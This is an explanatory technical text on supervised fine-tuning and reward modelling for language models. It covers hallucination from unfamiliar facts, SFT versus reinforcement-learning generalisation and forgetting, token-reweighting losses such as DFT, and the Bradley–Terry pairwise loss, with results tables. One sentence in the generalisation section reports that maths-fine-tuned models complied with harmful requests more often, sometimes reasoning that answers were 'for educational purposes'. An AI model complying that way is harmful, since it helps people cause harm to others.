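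When Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the models did no worse on longer tasks. Their simplified tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result. Error growing with the square of the task's length is therefore a poor prediction for chatbots, though a model trained only on flawless answers may still be bad at correcting itself.

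One remedy from robotics is to let the imitator act, then ask an expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, this cannot improve on ordinary imitation in the worst case, although they expect practical benefits. Another remedy is to train the model on responses that contain a mistake and then its correction. But unless the developer excludes the mistake from the loss, this also trains the model to make the mistake.

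### Why a worse validation loss can accompany better answers

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training, began to rise after the first epoch, when many developers would have stopped. But reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with more epochs, and Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score.

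Both results can be true because the validation loss measures the probability of one person's exact words, whereas a rater judges what the model writes. Suppose there are ten new prompts, each with one good answer. After one epoch, the model gives every good answer a probability of 0.6, so its average loss is 0.51 and 60% of its answers are good. After more training, it gives the good answer a probability of 0.95 on nine prompts but only 0.001 on the tenth. The average loss rises to 0.74, mostly because of the tenth prompt, while the share of good answers rises to about 86%.

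The loss can also rise when the model starts to favour one of several ways to answer. In the example of A and B, the expected loss rises from 0.673 to 0.984 when the model goes from giving A 60% of the time to 90%. Raters will still prefer the model that gives A more often if A is the better answer.

More recent experiments on reasoning also favour several epochs. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on maths problems with long chains of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning written out before the answer. They held the number of parameter updates at 640. The model scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, after eight passes through about 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8% after one pass through about 20,000. After eight passes through the larger set, in bigger batches, it scored 63.3%.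 But after 16 epochs at a high learning rate that never decreased, scores fell on most tests, including maths.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Long training is riskier when the demonstrations contain unfamiliar facts. To test this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took Google's base model PaLM 2-S and questions such as "Where is Benedict located?". They first collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, ten by always choosing the most probable token and 160 by random sampling. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

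- *HighlyKnown*: the most probable answer was right every time.
- *MaybeKnown*: the most probable answer was right some of the time.
- *WeaklyKnown*: the most probable answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was.
- *Unknown*: no answer was right.

They fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets from each category and tested it on other questions. They measured accuracy at the best stopping point, after roughly 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs, when the model had fitted every training example.

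| Facts in the training data | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model trained on unknown facts also became worse at recalling facts that the base model had known well. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so with early stopping it had fitted few of them, and removing them from mixed datasets made almost no difference.

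The SFT loss treats an unknown fact like any other improbable response. Its gradient raises the probability of the demonstrated place name whether or not the network has any information pointing to it. One general habit that fits such data is naming something specific even without that information. The harm spread beyond the kinds of question in the training data, though it was weaker there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that learning new facts makes the answers' names more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

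Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Over the whole test, relabelling reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. When the relabelled model was trained for 50 epochs instead, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%.

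All these results come from one model and short factual questions, and they use test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* argues that such studies mostly mixed different types of knowledge during training, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm. The results also don't necessarily conflict with InstructGPT's 16 epochs. Open question answering made up only 12.4% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, and better style and closer attention to instructions may influence raters more than a few lost facts do.

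### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known evidence that SFT generalises badly comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four card values into 24. The training prompts set jacks, queens and kings all to 10, and the test prompts set them to 11, 12 and 13. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. Both tasks had versions with and without images.

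Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward, so there was no learned reward model. The table shows success rates for the card task and per-step accuracy for the navigation task, both under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
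|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The SFT loss allows this failure because, if every training prompt states the same rule, a model that reads the rule and a model that always counts a king as 10 have the same loss. But reinforcement learning used the same single rule, and those two models would also get the same reward, so the ambiguity explains why SFT could fail but not why reinforcement learning did better.

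Part of reinforcement learning's advantage came from letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. On the text card game, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round. SFT was also necessary in this setting. When Chu and colleagues skipped it, the base model's output was too rambling for reinforcement learning to improve the model, and every run failed.

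*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) later attributed much of SFT's poor generalisation to fixed prompts in the training data. When the instructions vary during training, a model that ignores them has a higher loss, and SFT generalises well to new instructions. With chains of thought added, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks, including harder versions of the tasks.

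Ren and colleagues found that the length of training also matters. After one epoch on maths, their model improved at maths but gained little elsewhere and got worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, many scores dipped and then recovered. Code generation finished at 55.1%, up from 37.5% for the base model, and instruction following at 68.9%, up from 64.2%. Training instead on a maths dataset with lower-quality solutions cut the code score to 20.4%. Smaller models tended to copy the length of the demonstrations without gaining much accuracy. The trained models also complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

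A fair comparison with reinforcement learning also needs equal amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse, but it used one correct response per problem while reinforcement learning used eight responses. Training SFT on about 39,000 correct responses, as many as reinforcement learning had found, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses made SFT roughly as good as reinforcement learning or better.

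Imitating wrong answers helps, which is odd because the SFT loss gives them the same weight as right ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful intermediate steps. Their result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because 90% of the responses in the best SFT dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The averages may also reflect formatting. One SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get about 10%, so it probably failed to give answers in the expected form.

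*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats the generalisation gap between RL and SFT as real for models that handle both images and text, and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT data. On the present evidence, "SFT memorises" is a fair warning about training on narrow data with fixed instructions, but it does not describe a general property of the loss.

### Forgetting

Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that the new data doesn't cover. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on a robot task and, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. SFT lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, most sharply after training on maths, while reinforcement learning left them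 nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% for the language models. Changes in the network's parameters or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well.

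SFT can move a model further from its original distribution than reinforcement learning does. Suppose the original model writes correct response A with probability 0.7, correct response B with 0.1 and a wrong response with 0.2. The nearest distribution with no wrong answers keeps A and B in proportion, at 0.875 and 0.125, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.22. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this nearest solution. But if the demonstrators always write B, the SFT optimum puts all its probability on B, which has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the original.

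Two further experiments suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the training data and not the loss. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also compared four training methods on the science questions. Methods that used the model's own fresh responses caused little forgetting and those that used outside responses caused more, whether or not they included incorrect responses as negative examples. One of the methods that caused little forgetting amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew as training proceeds.

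*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that language models forget more with SFT than with reinforcement learning. This may be surprising, given the direction of the KL divergence that SFT minimises. That divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything the demonstrators write, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on a few good responses and so might seem more likely to erase old behaviour. The paper studied this using simple bell-shaped distributions. SFT forgot less when the initial distribution had one peak, but reinforcement learning was more robust when it had several, which is probably closer to a language model.

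Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, and they tested only fairly small models. Training on the model's own answers works only if some of them are correct. When none are, developers still need outside demonstrations, which are likely to shift the model the most.

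## Should every token of a demonstration count equally?

The plain SFT loss gives every counted token the same weight, but its gradient is largest for the tokens the model least expected. An unexpected token can be what the demonstration has to teach, such as the right dose of a medicine, or just a choice of wording, such as opening a solution with "Let" where the model would have written "We". Since 2025, several groups have proposed losses that give improbable tokens less weight. These losses have produced large gains in mathematics but much less consistent results elsewhere.

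### SFT written as reinforcement learning

The best-known proposal, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), starts from a comparison with reinforcement learning. There the model samples a response $y$, receives a reward $r(x,y)$, and follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

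SFT doesn't sample anything, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that its gradient can take the same form. For a demonstrated response $y^*$, they multiply and divide by the probability of sampling it:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

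On this reading, SFT gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, then multiplies the reward by $1/\pi_\theta$. Wu and colleagues regard this weight as a fault. It grows without limit as the demonstrated response becomes less probable, which they argue makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples. They cancel it by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability, one token at a time:

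$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t,\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes the training code treat the factor as a constant when it computes gradients. Each term then has the gradient $-p_t\cdot\nabla p_t/p_t=-\nabla p_t$. DFT therefore raises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas SFT raises the sum of their logarithms.

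### Does the argument hold?

The weight is less dangerous than it looks, because a response with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100 but would be sampled only about once in 100 tries, so the two factors cancel on average. SFT computes this average directly from the demonstration, which avoids the occasional huge update that sampling would produce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, which re-examines DFT and similar methods. They add that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. For a demonstrated token with probability $p$, its size is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT.

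| Probability of the demonstrated token | Gradient on its logit, SFT | Gradient on its logit, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DFT's gradient is no larger for a token the model gives a probability of 1% than for one it gives 99%, so the unlikely tokens that dominate the SFT gradient have little effect under DFT.

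DFT also has a different optimum from SFT. In the earlier example, where demonstrators split 60:40 between answers A and B, the SFT loss is lowest when the model writes A with probability $a=0.6$. If each answer is a single token, DFT maximises $0.6a+0.4(1-a)=0.4+0.2a$, which is highest at $a=1$, so it trains the model to give the majority answer every time. That helps if the majority is right and one answer is enough, but it removes good alternatives.

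The link with reinforcement learning is also loose, so DFT has to be justified by its results. Weighting whole responses would give the true policy gradient for an exact-match reward, but a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about $10^{-30}$, so the model learns almost nothing from it. When Wu and colleagues tried this on a small maths model, its average score fell from 15.92% to 15.75%. Weighting token by token works far better, but it keeps SFT's teacher forcing, which reinforcement learning doesn't use.

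### Large gains in mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath dataset, then tested the models on five maths benchmarks, averaging accuracy over 16 sampled answers to each question.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19% | 3.24% | 4.65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 6.33% | 11.02% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64% | 9.82% | 18.15% |
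| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92% | 18.01% | 31.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25% | 23.62% | 37.15% |

DFT improved the models on some of the harder benchmarks where SFT made them worse. On OlympiadBench, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.88% before fine-tuning, 12.63% after SFT and 27.08% after DFT. DFT stayed ahead at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried on this model, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the difference.

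One plausible explanation is that NuminaMath contains many tokens that aren't worth imitating. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the ordinary SFT loss but dropping every token the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.16%, compared with 22.67% for full SFT and 36.51% for a loss with the same gradient as DFT. Removing the improbable tokens was therefore enough to produce the whole gain. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Cleaner data also narrowed the gap between SFT and DFT. With solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, filtered for correctness, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 29.16% with SFT and 38.19% with DFT, although this run also made three passes through the data instead of one.

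The model's greater confidence may also explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues sampled answers from the model's probabilities without sharpening them, so a long solution offered many chances to pick a bad token. A loss that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens reduces that risk.

An experiment by Li, He and colleagues supports this explanation. Their method, SCALE, begins with ordinary SFT using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It then freezes all the parameters and learns multipliers that can strengthen, weaken or reverse the change SFT made. SCALE trains these multipliers only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, with no reward for matching the demonstrated token. The average maths score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.47% to 37.84%, above the 32.81% that DFT achieved in the same tests. Training the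 multipliers on the SFT loss instead gave a score of only 16.17%.

The 37.84% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 42 multiplier ranges, chosen on the test benchmarks. But selection is unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points, and even multipliers restricted to between 0 and 1 beat ordinary SFT. Much of DFT's gain in mathematics could therefore come from concentrating the model's probability on fewer tokens. A lower sampling temperature, which favours probable tokens, might recover some of that gain without changing the loss.

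### When the unlikely token is the lesson

DFT has more trouble with facts the model hasn't already learned. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised its accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. An unfamiliar answer starts with a low probability, so DFT gives it little weight and mostly reinforces answers the model already considered likely. Gekhman and colleagues found that fitting new facts damaged a model's recall of those it had already learned, which is some reason to avoid teaching them, but in this test avoiding them also meant losing the entire gain from SFT.

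To find out when each loss works, Li, Qiu and colleagues studied a family that contains both:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha},\qquad \text{size of the gradient on the logit}=p^{\alpha}(1-p).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $f_\alpha$ becomes $-\log p$, the SFT loss. At $\alpha=1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT, and larger values of $\alpha$ concentrate the gradient on tokens that are already probable. They hypothesised that the best choice depends on how well pretraining has prepared the model for the task. They measured this by the average probability that the model gave to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning, which was 0.76 to 0.81 for maths, about 0.50 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles made of letters drawn with keyboard characters.

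The results fitted the hypothesis. Losses that give less weight to improbable tokens did better than SFT in maths, SFT did better on the puzzles, and the two were nearly equal in medicine. Li, Qiu and colleagues also give a theoretical condition under which training with each loss progresses faster, and it follows the same pattern.

Other experiments make the rule look less reliable. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in both directions on the same medical dataset. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, SFT averaged 47.41% and probability weighting 38.60%, but with Qwen2.5-7B, SFT averaged 40.36% and weighting 47.42%. Even in maths, where weighting should win, it scored 32.20% against SFT's 40.55% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on a dataset of long reasoning traces. On the same data, weighting nearly doubled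 the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. In programming, Li, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.04% with DFT and 45.72% with ordinary SFT.

One weakness of the rule is that it averages over tokens. A medical answer may consist mostly of predictable prose and contain one drug name to which the model assigns a very low probability. The average probability would be high, yet DFT would give the token that matters, the drug name, almost no weight.

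### SFT on filtered data as a bound on reward

A more careful connection between SFT and reinforcement learning applies when developers filter their demonstrations. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set it out, building on work by Qin and Springenberg from the same year. Suppose responses come from a distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. Let the reward $R$ be 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. If $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ covers every response the policy might write, the policy's expected reward is

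$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}[\,uR\,],\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Because $u\ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$,

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}[R\,(1+\log u)]\;=\;c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\,\text{kept}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]+\text{constant},$$

where $c$ is the share of responses that pass. The expectation on the right is minus the SFT loss on the kept responses, so lowering that loss raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. The filter supplies the information about quality that the SFT formula itself lacks.

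The bound is exact when the policy matches the data ($u=1$) and loosens as the two diverge. If the policy is twice as likely as the data to produce a response, the bound replaces 2 with 1.69. If it is a hundred times less likely, the bound replaces 0.01 with −3.61. SFT therefore penalises a model heavily for giving one accepted response a low probability, even if the model produces other responses that would pass the check just as well.

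Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, gives each example a weight that can tighten the bound, but it needs a separate reference model to compute the weights. In Wu and colleagues' maths tests, it scored below DFT on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 39.60% and DFT scored 37.15%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that DFT amounts to another choice of weights, and that its bound is tighter than SFT's whenever the model gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. But their proof covers weights on whole responses, the version that failed to improve the small maths model, so it doesn't explain why weighting individual tokens works.

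Their second finding, which has more practical use, is that DFT can make a model drift far from where it started, because probable tokens receive larger updates and become even more probable. Anchored SFT (ASFT) adds a penalty for this drift to the DFT loss, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and tested it on three medical benchmarks. The model had averaged 31.38% on these benchmarks before fine-tuning.

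| Training examples | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37% | 29.19% | 42.03% |
| 30,000 | 36.02% | 33.14% | 42.01% |
| 100,000 | 35.71% | 38.06% | 39.98% |

With little data, DFT made the model worse. With 100,000 examples it overtook SFT, perhaps because many small updates eventually raise the probability of even unlikely tokens. ASFT did best at every dataset size, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT gave 30.95% with 10,000 examples, so the penalty alone doesn't explain ASFT's results. A penalty for moving away from the base model also can't supply missing medical facts, so ASFT probably helps the model use knowledge it already had. ASFT keeps a second copy of the model for the comparison, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A LoRA version avoided most of this increase and scored 39.45%.

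### What should replace the demonstrated token?

Reducing a token's weight leaves open what the model should predict in its place. Xie and colleagues make this choice visible by working backwards from the gradient. Because the cross-entropy gradient is the prediction minus the target, subtracting any loss's gradient $g_k$ from the prediction gives the target that the loss implies, $Q_k=p_k-g_k$. If the demonstrated token has weight $w$, the target is

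$$Q=w\cdot(\text{all probability on the demonstrated token})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{the model's current prediction}).$$

In the earlier three-token example, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.844, "Lyon" 0.114 and "What" 0.042. If the demonstration says "What", the SFT target puts all the probability on that token. DFT gives the token a weight of 0.042, so its target is 0.809 for "Paris", 0.109 for "Lyon" and 0.082 for "What". Most of this target is the model's own prediction, which contributes no correction, and that is a problem only if the model was wrong.

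Target-SFT, Xie and colleagues' method, fills the second part with a blend of the model's prediction and that of a teacher, usually the publicly available instruction-tuned version of the same model. The teacher gets more weight when the demonstrated token is less probable. Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 38.05% with Target-SFT, compared with 32.94% with probability weighting and 30.83% with a fixed mixture of teacher and demonstration. Target-SFT also removed the deficit on medical questions with LLaMA-3.1-8B, scoring 47.73%. But the comparison with SFT is uneven, because the teacher has already had the kind of training the student is receiving, and its predictions carry information that the demonstrations don't.

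### Taking the weights from a frozen model

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes DFT's drift to its token weights, which come from the model being trained and so change with every update. On held-out medical answers, the correlation between token probabilities before and during DFT quickly fell to about 0.8. The probabilities of initially likely tokens rose towards 1, and those of the least likely tokens fell towards 0.

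PriFT computes the weights once, from the model before fine-tuning, which changes the optimum. Suppose that model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, while demonstrators still split 60:40. With fixed weights, the best prediction is proportional to frequency times weight, which is 0.48 for A and 0.08 for B, or 86% and 14% after normalizing. DFT would instead move towards 100% for A.

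A second version, PriFT-mass, replaces the weights with a mask. It adds a token's probability to those of all equally or less likely tokens, and keeps the token if the total is at least 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.1 is kept if it is the most likely token, but dropped if another token has a probability above 0.5. DFT treats these cases alike, although the model is uncertain in the first and favors a different token in the second.

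On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy over 16 sampled answers and the share of problems that at least one of the 16 answers solved.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95% | 64.12% |
| SFT | 23.54% | 55.52% |
| DFT | 35.89% | 53.86% |
| PriFT, probability weights | 39.65% | 68.62% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67% | 69.60% |

DFT made individual answers much more accurate but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all, as one would expect from a loss that favours a single answer.

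The lost variety can matter when reinforcement learning follows. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.36% with DFT and 23.22% with SFT before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the DFT model scored 39.63%, the SFT model 42.67%, and the PriFT-mass model 47.65%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the DFT model still led the SFT model after reinforcement learning, 35.22% to 32.22%. It can therefore be a mistake to choose an SFT loss by the scores right after fine-tuning, though these two models don't show how often.

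### From maths to open-ended chat

Most of these tests have answers that a program can check. In one experiment closer to chat, Wu and colleagues trained models on the highest-scoring responses to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of responses with quality scores, but they evaluated the models only on programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% on the HumanEval benchmark before this fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT. Li, Qiu and colleagues extended their comparison to general instruction tuning and concluded overall that no single loss is best in every setting.

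DFT has drawbacks for chat, at least when training a base model. The first word of a direct answer can start with a low probability, and the end-of-turn token may be almost new to the model. If the end-of-turn token has a probability of 0.001, DFT's gradient on it would be a thousand times smaller than SFT's, so the chatbot could be slow to learn when to stop. A developer could avoid this by giving the template's special tokens full weight or by using ordinary SFT first.

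Open-ended requests have many good answers. A maths student needs one correct solution, but a user who asks for five story ideas would notice if the model had learned to favour the most common one. Accuracy on maths problems can't measure this reduced variety, so human ratings of several sampled responses to the same request would be a more relevant test.

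## How does the pairwise loss turn comparisons into a score?

A person who compares two responses to the same request records only which one is better. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, including those that nobody has compared. A network trained with the pairwise loss supplies that number. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

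### From match results to a loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as its most notable applications. The model gives each item a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

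An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three quarters of their matches. A network's output can be negative, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, $r=\log s$, which can be any number. For a chosen response with score $r_c$ and a rejected one with score $r_r$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_c}$ gives

$$P(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)=\frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

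Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the loss from this formula by maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the recorded choices is the product of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the pairs. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum, to which each pair contributes

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big).$$

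Papers use both forms. Lambert warns that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. Without the logarithm, pairs that the model gets badly wrong would have almost no influence on training. Dynamic Fine-Tuning differs from SFT in the same way, with the same effect.

The loss is also a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of features. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, $r=w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the list of features, $w$ their weights and $b$ a constant. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so $\Delta=w\cdot(h_c-h_r)$. The loss is then logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, and the outcome is always "yes, the first one won". A. Springall studied a version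 with such weighted sums in 1973, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bradley–Terry model* gives its formula. Modern reward models differ mainly in that a neural network computes the features.

### What a difference in scores means

Solving $P=\sigma(\Delta)$ for the difference gives $\Delta=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds that the chosen response wins. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. If many raters compared the same two responses and 75% preferred the first, the average loss would be lowest at $\Delta=\log 3\approx1.10$. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale, with a difference of 1 here corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

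Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the assumptions about raters behind this formula. Each response has a true value, and each rater perceives that value plus a personal error, then picks the response that seems better. If the difference between a rater's two errors follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one, the probability of preferring the first response is exactly $\sigma(\Delta)$. Normally distributed errors would give the slightly different curve used in an older model by Louis Thurstone, so the choice of $\sigma$ is partly a matter of mathematical convenience.

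Developers can check the resulting probabilities on pairs they kept out of training. Among pairs where the model gives one response a lead of about 1, raters should have preferred that response about 73% of the time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran this check in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, while using open models to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summaries. Accuracy rose with the size of the lead but didn't match the predicted curve. They suspect that the varied validation data caused the mismatch.

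Reward modelling also has far fewer comparisons per item than sport does. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots about 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own separately adjustable score, a single win would be consistent with a lead of any size, and a new response would have no score. A reward model avoids these problems by using the same network to compute every score from the text, so a comparison of two explanations of the sky's colour also affects the scores of other explanations.

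### From video clips to chatbot answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The reward model predicted a reward for each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of those rewards. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

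OpenAI then applied the loss to text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model read a post with a complete summary and produced one number, rather than adding up rewards for separate moments. They interpreted this number as log odds. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to general requests for InstructGPT and replaced single pairs with rankings.

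### A language model with one output

At every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. In place of the layer that turns this list into logits, a reward model has a linear head, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_\phi(x,y)=w\cdot h_{\text{last}}+b.$$

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head has only 4,097 parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

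The score comes from the hidden state at the last real token, usually the token that marks the end of the response. A chatbot's network processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at this position can reflect the whole prompt and response. The code can also apply the head at earlier positions, but the loss never uses those values, so they mean little. In one summary that Huang and colleagues examined, the head gave −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65, the actual score, at the end token. They found that the values at positions before the end token were almost always negative.

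To find where to read the score, Lambert's example code counts the real tokens in each row, which works only if the padding is on the right. Huang and colleagues' code looks for the first padding token and steps back by one. If the developer had also used the end token for padding, this search would stop at the real end token, and the code would read the score one token too early. In the example above, it would return 0.24.

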